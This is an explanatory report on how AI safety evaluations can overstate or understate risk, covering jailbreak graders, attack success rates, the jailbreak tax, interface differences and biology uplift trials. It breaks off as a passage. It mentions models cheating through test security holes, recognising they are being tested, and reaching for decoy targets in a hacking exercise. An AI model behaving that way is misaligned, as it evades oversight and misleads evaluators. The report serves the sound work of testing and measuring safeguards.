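# Safety evaluations that err in both directions, and what false alarms cost

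## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to be wrong in both directions?

A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI model could do serious harm, or whether the protections around it would prevent that harm. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The methods are new, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current ones do not reliably assess either what models can do or how they tend to behave.

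Unreliable tests can make a model look safer than it is. They can also make it look more dangerous than it is, or make its protections look weaker than they are. Both kinds of error occur, but that doesn't establish which is more common or which does more harm.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as helping with biology or finding software flaws. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common designs. Evaluators may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. They may test for a "bottleneck" skill, one that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack, giving some participants the model and others only conventional resources. This last design measures uplift, which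 is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. All three designs depend on elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give.

A safeguard evaluation tests how well protections such as refusals and filters prevent harmful use. Testers send harmful requests, often worded as "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to bypass the protections), and a grader decides whether each response is harmful. The grader may be a person, a rule or another model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful.

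A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance to act badly, for example when testers leave open a security hole that would let it cheat. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates these evaluations.

OpenAI used all three before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise, it never went after the decoy targets, which Sol, with production safeguards off, tried to reach in 56% of tests. The capability result was a reason to withhold the model, while the other two were reasons to release it. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while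 it strengthened protections, then planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers.

A company safety framework is a published policy that describes how a developer will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

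Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows the usual order of steps. Evaluators first estimate how close the model is to a threshold, with "alert thresholds" set early enough to give warning. If the model has reached no threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable and continues. If it has reached one, the company adds safeguards, assesses how well they work and estimates the risk that remains, called the residual risk. It releases the model only if it judges that risk acceptable.

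### False alarms and misses

A safety evaluation gives a false alarm when it rates something safe as dangerous or a sound safeguard as broken. A miss is the reverse error, in which it rates something dangerous as safe or a broken safeguard as sound.

These definitions put capability errors and safeguard errors on one scale, because both feed into the estimate of residual risk. Take some invented figures. Without protection, a model would give real help with 50 of every 100 harmful requests, and its filters stop 90% of that help, so 5 requests in 100 succeed. Now let the evaluators get one of the two numbers wrong:

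| Error | Real help without filters | Share the filters stop | Estimated successes per 100 | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90% | 5 | – |
| Risk overstated | 100 | 90% | 10 | False alarm |
| Mitigation understated | 50 | 80% | 10 | False alarm |
| Risk understated | 25 | 90% | 2.5 | Miss |
| Mitigation overstated | 50 | 95% | 2.5 | Miss |

Overstating the risk and understating the mitigation both double the estimate. When exaggerated, "the filters are weak" and "the model is dangerous" are the same mistake, even though the first sounds like sober criticism of a company and the second can sound like alarmism. Likewise, a developer that oversells its filters errs in the same direction as one that plays down what its model can do. The errors can also cancel. Evaluators who overstate the model's ability as 100 and the filters' effectiveness as 95% get the right answer, 5,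 by luck.

### Random error, bias and validity

Some error is random. Models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a test covers only a sample of the prompts it could have used. Suppose a jailbreak's true success rate is 10%. With *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). This is about 4 percentage points for 50 attempts, so a measured rate of 2% or 18% would be unremarkable. For 5,000 attempts, it is about 0.4 points.

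Small samples of models cause the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, meaning models that act through tools. Among their first seven models, those that completed less of the harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless activity as harmless, which looked like a trade-off. The rank correlation was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relation. With 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

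Bias is different because it pushes the result the same way every time, so more data does not remove it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions it works with), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test many times would have made the estimate more precise, but it would have stayed near 5%.

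Graders can also introduce bias, though it is harder to say what the right answer was. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 openly available models to the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, then scored the same answers with the graders of five benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own grader marked 97% as unsafe, while the others marked roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. Since the answers were identical, sampling explains none of that spread. The 97% grader treats almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the 12% grader requires specific harmful detail. Bias is the distance from a true value, so whether 97% is biased depends on which definition of "unsafe" the evaluation is meant to use.

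That is a question of validity: whether the test measures the harm of concern or something else. A test can be perfectly consistent and still fail on this. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover. It helps to think of a chain with two links:

score → ability measured → harm feared

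A model's score can overstate or understate its ability. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks the reader to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Plenty of people who fail the first question will pass the second, so a high multiple-choice score may overstate what a model knows. Contamination, where test material has leaked into a model's training data, can also inflate a score. Astra got 100% on a benchmark of software exploits, and OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra still did far better than its predecessor. Conversely, a model that refuses to answer gets a low score, which evaluators can mistake for inability.

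The link from ability to harm is usually the weaker one. Batalis, a biochemist by training, notes that spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The Frontier Model Forum lists problems that can make evaluations overstate or understate the danger. They overstate it when tests of isolated tasks leave out outside obstacles, such as restricted access to hazardous materials, or when human trials give participants a laboratory and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find alone. They understate it when a model that fails the chosen bottleneck test can still help in some way nobody tested, or when an attacker can combine two models that each cover the other's weakness.

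A capability test can raise a false alarm because a model that completes the test task may still be unable to cause the harm in question. Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task conclusively establishes the ability, while failing proves little because better elicitation might always uncover more. On this view, test results are lower bounds, and nearly all errors would be misses. But the results are lower bounds on performance at the test task, not on harm, and they concede in the same paper that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Contaminated tests can also cause false alarms, but they are not a full answer to the argument because they can be fixed.

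Validity seems to suffer more for some harms than for others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. One plausible reason is that a grader can recognise instructions for fraud from the text alone. For hate speech, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that it matters who is speaking and to whom, which a benchmark prompt often leaves out.

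### One test, a hundred models

Even when a test is fairly good, most of its alarms can be false. Four quantities help explain why. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of safe models that it clears. The base rate is the share of all the models tested that are dangerous. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. (These figures are invented too.)

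| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 correct alarms | 9 false alarms | 17 |
| Clearance | 2 misses | 81 correct clearances | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Nine of the 17 alarms are false, so precision is 47%. The test errs on only a tenth of the safe models, but there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

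With the same test, precision drops to about 7% at a base rate of 1% and rises to 89% at a base rate of 50%. So the reliability of an alarm depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the test.

Overall accuracy is not much use here either. The test gets 89 of the 100 models right, and an evaluator who cleared every model would get 90. Other summary scores can favor flagging everything. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models to label records of AI agents at work as unsafe or benign, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision with sensitivity and gives no direct credit for correct clearances. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models tested, even though those five can distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some degree. The model o3-mini scored only slightly higher, at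 0.702, although it correctly cleared 97% of the benign records.

The 100-model table simplifies reality in a few ways. The base rate for real models is unknown, and measuring sensitivity and specificity directly would require a set of models whose true danger is already known. Developers also test hardest the models they already suspect, for which the base rate is presumably higher and an alarm more believable. Some results fit none of the four cells because they fall in a grey zone, where the evidence shows neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high.

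### Why misses get more attention

The obvious reason to worry more about misses is that they can end in an attack or an accident. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may deliberately send too many models on for further assessment because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That seems right when an alarm leads only to another test. It is less obvious when an alarm keeps a model off the market for months, and the right threshold then depends on how much harm each error does.

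The other reason is that false alarms are hard to see. After a miss, the company releases a dangerous model, and investigators can trace any harm that follows back to the test. After a false alarm, the company withholds or restricts a harmless model and no harm follows, but that is also the result of a correct alarm if the safeguards work. From outside, the nine false alarms in the table look the same as the eight correct ones. Releasing all 17 models without safeguards would show which were which, but no responsible developer would do that.

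Misses can also stay hidden if nobody misuses the dangerous model. But misuse can reveal a miss without anyone looking for it, whereas someone has to look for a false alarm. A better experiment may find one, though this can be slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and still found the results ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Looking for a false alarm takes much less work when the evaluators have kept the model's answers, since other people can then grade them again.

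## How can a test make a working safeguard look broken?

A safeguard test produces a percentage that depends not only on the safeguard but also on the requests the testers chose, how they set up the model, and the grader they picked to decide which responses were harmful. A mistake in any of these can produce the same number as a weak safeguard. Grading mistakes are the best documented, probably because anyone with the saved responses can look for them.

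### From a response to a success rate

The grader compares each saved response with the request and marks whether the attack succeeded, counting a refusal as a failed attack. The testers then divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. Some graders instead give a score between 0 and 1, and the testers count everything above a cut-off as a success. Human grading gets expensive once there are thousands of responses, so most testers automate it. The simplest automated graders are keyword rules, which search the response for phrases such as "I cannot". Others are language models prompted with grading instructions or trained to grade.

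Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts, mostly refusals, that it marks as successes anyway. If *t* is the true success rate, the test will report

observed rate = *t* × TPR + (1 − *t*) × FPR

The first term is the real successes that the grader catches, and the second is the refusals it miscounts. Solving for *t* gives the correction:

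true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a defence cuts the true attack success rate from 10% to 2%. The grader catches 90% of real successes with or without the defence, but it wrongly flags 30% of refusals as successes without the defence and 40% with it.

| Per 100 attempts | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 2 |
| Real successes the grader catches | 9 | 1.8 |
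| Refusals it flags by mistake | 27 | 39.2 |
| Observed success rate | 36% | 41% |

The defence stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the test makes it look harmful because the measured success rate rose from 36% to 41%. The formula recovers the true rates, which are (36 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 10% without the defence and (41 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 2% with it.

If the false-positive rate had stayed at 30% in both columns, the observed rate would have fallen from 36% to 31%, which hides most of the improvement but still shows one. The result can reverse only if the grader errs at different rates on the two sets of responses, so testers need to measure the error rates separately for each condition. A tester who measured 30% on the undefended model and applied it to both conditions would wrongly adjust the defended rate to 18%.

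When true rates are low, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If the testers estimated the defended false-positive rate at 38% instead of 40%, they would get a corrected rate of about 6%, and at 42% they would get −2%, which is impossible. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to even 2 points takes about 600 hand-labelled refusals. The formula can show how large the problem could be, but improving the grader usually helps more than refining the correction.

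Some researchers use a shortcut and multiply the observed rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the undefended column, precision is 9 / 36, or 25%, and the shortcut gives 9% instead of 10% because it leaves out the successes that the grader missed. That error is small here, but a bigger problem is that precision falls with the base rate, the share of attacks that really work. Precision is only about 4% in the defended column, so a figure from one set of responses can be badly wrong for another.

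### A regrading that changed the answer

Something close to the invented example happened in late March 2026, when Failure First, a small independent project, tested three defences. Each was a set of safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message). The project ran ten attack scenarios on three models, with each defence and with none, producing 120 responses. Using a keyword grader, it found only a modest effect and reported this as evidence that such defences don't work. It then regraded the same responses with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

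| Condition | Success rate, keyword grader | Success rate, language-model grader |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 33% |
| One-line safety instruction | 40% | 7% |
| Five safety rules | 40% | 3% |
| Instructions for detecting attacks | 30% | 7% |

The keyword grader checked for step-by-step formatting, on-topic content and the absence of stock refusal phrases. Models with safety instructions often discussed the request at some length, explained what was wrong with it and then declined, and the grader counted the discussion as compliance. In scenarios that required a fixed data format, these models sometimes returned valid data with the "action" field set to "refuse", and the grader counted that as compliance too.

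The counts give an estimate of the keyword grader's false alarm rates, with 30 responses in each condition. If the second grader is correct and the keyword grader caught every real success, the keyword grader wrongly flagged 5 of 20 failed attempts without a defence (25%), 10 of 28 with the one-line instruction (36%), 11 of 29 with the five rules (38%) and 7 of 28 with the attack-detection instructions (25%). A defence therefore doesn't always make this kind of grader worse. If the keyword grader missed some real successes, all four rates were higher.

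The small counts are also the main reason for caution. A fall from 33% to 3% is a fall from ten responses to one, and Failure First reports that no comparison between two conditions was statistically significant after correction. The models tested were free-tier, and may behave differently from the leading systems. The reference grader was also a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the project calls a better grader but not ground truth. If it tends to overlook harm in long, careful-sounding responses, the defences will look better in the second column than they were.

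Failure First retracted its claim that simple defences do nothing for "permissive" models. It had based the claim on a keyword grader that put one of the three models at 80% with no defence and at 80% with each of two defences. The regraded figures were 10% (one response in ten) with no defence, 10% with the one-line instruction and 0% with the five rules. The original claim fails because the model was hardly permissive to begin with, but these figures are very thin evidence that the defences worked on it.

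In a larger Failure First set of 4,875 results scored by both kinds of grader, the language model confirmed only 33% of the successes that the keyword grader had flagged. The project suggests that a published keyword-based rate of 60% might really be nearer 20%. But the 33% is a precision, which depends on the mix of models and attacks tested. On a model that gives in most of the time, most of the same grader's flags would be right. Keyword grading seems likely to inflate success rates, but these results don't justify dividing other people's rates by three.

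### How good are the graders?

Souly, Lu and colleagues had noticed the problem two years earlier, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Many jailbreak papers reported success rates near 100%, and one published method supposedly worked on GPT-4 in 43% of attempts. When the team tried to reproduce that result, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They paid five people to score 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), then compared these scores with those of seven existing graders. The grader that searched for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average. The attacks it rated as strongest also tended to be ones that people rated as weak, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between its ordering and the human one. OpenAI's moderation filter, which some researchers had used as a grader, understated harm by 0.16. No grader was better at giving harmless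 responses low scores, but the filter did this by flagging very little. On responses that people did score as harmful, it was off by 0.76 on average.

Souly and colleagues' own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and scores everything else by how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with the last two terms scaled from 0 to 1. The version that relies on a prompted language model overstated harm by only about 0.01.

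Better grading doesn't help if the request was never harmful. Souly and colleagues found a request in one prompt set for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. A test that counts only refusals as passes will record that response as a broken safeguard. Another prompt set included an unanswerable question, asking whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any symptoms.

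By 2026 most testers graded responses with language models instead of keywords. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March, argues that these graders are barely better than guessing in tests with deliberate attacks. The researchers tested four open-weight models (which anyone can download) using 100 harmful requests and five ways of putting them, from asking directly to automated attacks. Human labellers gave the responses 6,642 scores from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared four language-model graders with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 responses. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would get 50%. The grader that comes with the HarmBench benchmark scored 45% on one model's responses to direct requests and 58% on another's. Pooling the graders didn't fix this. On some requests, nearly all of them disagreed with the human labellers.

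These figures need a large qualification because they come from a skewed sample. To save money, the researchers ran one automatic grader over everything first and had people label only the responses it marked as harmful. Plain refusals, which make up most of any such test and are easy for almost any grader, mostly never reached the labellers. The first grader had therefore already misjudged every harmless response in the set, which makes chance-level accuracy much less surprising than it would be on a whole test. The results also reveal little about misses, because nobody checked the responses that the first grader had passed as safe. It is also unclear how many of that grader's flags were right, because the paper gives 1,437 of the 6,642 samples as harmful, which is about 22%, but also gives the harmful share as 78%.

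Its point about rankings holds up better because it depends on how testers count successes. Many tests count a request as broken if the grader flags *any* response to it, however many attempts there were. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance probably rises more slowly, but one attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. That attack had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction.

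The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by precision, so the rate would also have been too low for an attack whose real successes the first grader tended to miss. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which seems sensible and takes little extra work.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reports results much more favourable to the graders. It tested six of them on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and on 95.2% of the 330 in the second, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

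JADES had some advantage on the first set, because the same team built both. Mu raises this and puts more weight on results that hold across both sets. JADES also led on the second set, which came from the makers of a competing grader, so the advantage probably doesn't explain much of its lead. The age of the responses may matter more. They came from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 and weaker models, and may contain few of the long, reasoned refusals that Failure First's grader misjudged.

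A 5.8% false-positive rate also distorts results more when the safeguard is strong, because there are fewer real successes to count. JADES's scores on the first set imply that it catches about nine in ten real successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 2% would be measured as about 7.5%, and three-quarters of the recorded successes would be false. Mu's second set shows the same effect with a weaker grader. Only 73 of its 330 responses were real successes. JailbreakBench's grader, which relies on a single overall verdict from a language model, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not real successes.

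Graders also miss harm. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four graders on 100 responses, half of them harmful, and on versions of those responses that a language model had rewritten in other styles. Human labellers' verdicts stayed almost exactly the same after the rewriting, but some of the graders' verdicts changed.

| Grader | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Miss rate, same content told as a story |
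|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful responses, each one counts for 2 points, so the small differences mean little. HarmBench's 24-point jump represents twelve responses, which is harder to attribute to noise.

Every grader in the table makes both kinds of mistake, and which kind dominates depends on the safeguard. A grader overstates the success rate when its false flags outnumber its misses, that is, when (1 − *t*) × FPR is larger than *t* × miss rate. The two balance at

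*t* = FPR / (FPR + miss rate)

ShieldGemma's false flags and misses cancel out when about 17% of attacks truly succeed. Below that balance point, it makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, and above it, the safeguard looks stronger than it is. WildGuard's balance point is about 86%, so it would overstate the success rate of almost any attack. Rewriting the responses as stories lowers HarmBench's balance point from 65% to 28%, because it then flags fewer responses and misses more of the harmful ones. For a model with strong protections, where the true rate is a few percent, false flags are the likelier problem with all four classifiers. Misses matter more when attacks often succeed, and they can then hide how weak the model's protections are.

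HarmBench's grader is a Llama 2 model that the benchmark's developers trained for the job, and it appears in all four of these studies.

| Study | Responses | Result for HarmBench's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 1,361 from four models | Average score within about 0.01 of people's |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half harmful | 83% accuracy |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same 100 told as stories | 75% accuracy |
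| Mu | First set of 400, refusals included | 88% accuracy |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Direct requests, responses another grader had flagged | 45% and 58% accuracy on two models |

Part of the spread comes from differences in what counted as harmful. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would have failed in practice. Souly and colleagues judged whether the response would be useful. The choice of responses matters at least as much, and Eiras and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this because they changed only the style. So testers can't use the error rates from the paper that introduced a grader in the correction formula. They have to hand-label a sample of their own responses, including some that the grader marked as safe.

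### Answers that get through but are worth less

Even when a grader correctly judges that the model complied, the success rate can overstate the harm, because getting past a safeguard sometimes makes the answer worse. Souly and colleagues found signs of this, and Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured it in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025).

The difficulty is that hardly anyone can check whether a model's weapon instructions are correct, and few people should try. Nikolić and colleagues got around this with questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models treat these as forbidden, so that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters refused more than 99% of them. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers that came through. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

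tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy lost when a jailbreak is used, was as high as 92% on mathematics. For the 70-billion-parameter model, whose normal accuracy was about 94%, the highest tax was 91%, leaving about 8% of the answers correct. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answer was, so a ranking by success rate can put a nearly useless attack above a dangerous one. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

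These percentages don't translate directly into reduced harm, because a flawed answer to a harmful request might still help somebody, while a wrong answer to a sum is worthless. But they do show that measuring whether the model answered is different from measuring whether the attacker got an answer as good as the model can give.

Nikolić and colleagues saw no sign that larger Llama models lost less capability when jailbroken. That has changed with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6. Discounting jailbreak success rates to account for poor answers was a reasonable way to avoid false alarms with the models of 2024, but with current models it risks missing safeguards that are actually broken.

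### Testing a different version from the one people use

Even a perfectly graded test goes wrong if the testers examined a different system from the one people use. A chatbot is a model plus default instructions, filters and often web search. Outside developers reach the same model through an API, an interface for sending it prompts from their own software, and may get it without some of those additions. A failure on the API may therefore not occur in the app. Similarly, a clean result in the app doesn't show that the API is safe, and people with bad intentions can use the API too.

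A dispute of this kind arose just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned. The test covered 151,872 answers from seven platforms across 63 contested races, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that in October's data, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

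Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of the one-in-three figure. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers were compared. Telling an error rate of 33% from one of 25% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 500 answers from each interface, so a check on a few dozen could easily miss the difference. The type of error also matters. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. That looks more like outdated information than a missing filter, although a product that searched the web or sent people to an official site might have prevented it. Based on what is public,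 the nonprofit has the stronger argument, but Anthropic's objection was fair and the testers were right to check.

NPR also ran a smaller test of whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter NPR had invented, and none did so for the independent. A grader who read only the first responses would record no failures, while one who read the whole conversations would record failures by four of the five chatbots. Anthropic also disputed the verdict, saying that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. The nonprofit's researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". More testing can't settle whether a list that matches a voter's stated views is a recommendation, because that depends on the rule.

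OpenAI complained that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT like that. Anthropic estimated that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations during one week of September. Both points bear on how much harm the failures do, but neither shows that the safeguard worked.

Anthropic had also recently changed the default instructions on its own site to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. So the web version and the API can differ in ways that affect a test like NPR's, and a result can go out of date within weeks even if the model stays the same. Testers can reduce these problems by recording the interface, the date and the instructions in force, and by running a sample through each version available to the public.

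### Results with and without safeguards

Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off deliberately to find out what the model can do, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its hacking tests on simulated company networks. Readers go wrong when they take such a result as a description of the product, or take a test of the product as a measure of what the model can do.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should publish results from testing their models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards indicate how much harm a model could do if somebody bypasses them, removes them by further training or steals the model, while tests with safeguards show whether they work. Bowen and colleagues found that in July 2025 most companies published only one of the two. OpenAI had published both for its model o1. Anthropic had reported on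 versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, and Google's document for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards on.

In the invented example from the first section, a model would help with 50 of 100 harmful requests without its filters and 5 with them. Publishing only the 50 makes the product look ten times as dangerous as it is. If only the 5 is published, readers can't tell that one effective way round the filters would bring back all 50. A second model with no filters, but only enough knowledge to help with 5 requests, would get the same score, and there would be no filters to bypass to raise it. The figure with safeguards on can also make a model look too dangerous when published alone, since readers who see that it complies with many harmful requests may not realise that it knows too little to be of use.

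Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to set off the filters. Then they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
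|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

In the table, o1 matches GPT-4o on knowledge and the two less knowledgeable models on compliance, so readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o was the worrying case and that o1's safety depended on its safeguards holding. The models are old and Bowen and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary, so the table is best read as an illustration of the method. The compliance column also depends on a grader, so it has all the problems described above.

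A company may have good reasons not to publish exactly how much its unprotected model knows about chemical weapons. Bowen and colleagues accept this, and ask companies at a minimum to say whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and to let government institutes test the version without safeguards under strict security. An outside tester with access to both versions could also help catch false alarms by checking whether a failure came from the safeguard or from the test setup. A safeguard that looks perfect in such a comparison might still block legitimate users, and detecting that takes a separate test with harmless requests.

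A reporting error can also make a good result look bad. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, a plot captioned "Dishonesty rate" shows the new model scoring highest, at 80.0%. The plot's title and the surrounding text suggest that it actually shows the honesty rate. A reader who relied on the caption would conclude that the most honest model on the plot was the least honest. A nearby plot of hallucination rates appears to have the same problem.

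## Did biology tests overstate what AI models let novices do?

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR (2026). That summer, Righetti and others tested whether such models would help novices in a real laboratory. The models made no detectable difference on the main measure.

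The trial counts against the more dramatic forecasts about AI and biological weapons, but it doesn't show that the warnings were a false alarm. It was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate, and the models it tested are now about a year and a half old.

### What the written tests leave out

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biological risk tests for four other companies, including xAI and DeepSeek.

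The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the hardest of the three. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments and often include a photograph. Its writers tried to choose questions that a web search wouldn't answer. The test-taker has to mark every correct statement in a list of four to ten, and no others. A blind guess succeeds about one time in 16 on the shortest lists and one in 1,000 on the longest, so high scores are hard to get by elimination. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

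LAB-Bench covers general research skills, such as reading figures and finding errors planted in published protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought many of these questions resembled a science quiz.

None of these tests involves physical lab work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers some tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), such as judging why an experiment probably failed, but it leaves out the physical skills that people learn by practising and the task of obtaining a laboratory and materials. The test also supplies questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer.

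Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. They didn't think the tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating stronger safeguards in May 2025, because the company had claimed only that it could no longer rule out the risk.

They were more critical of tests that companies described only briefly. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the level of concern at five times the score of people using only the internet, which it reported as 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the test was likely to overstate or understate the danger.

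### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Righetti helped to run. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had ten participants at most. This one had 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

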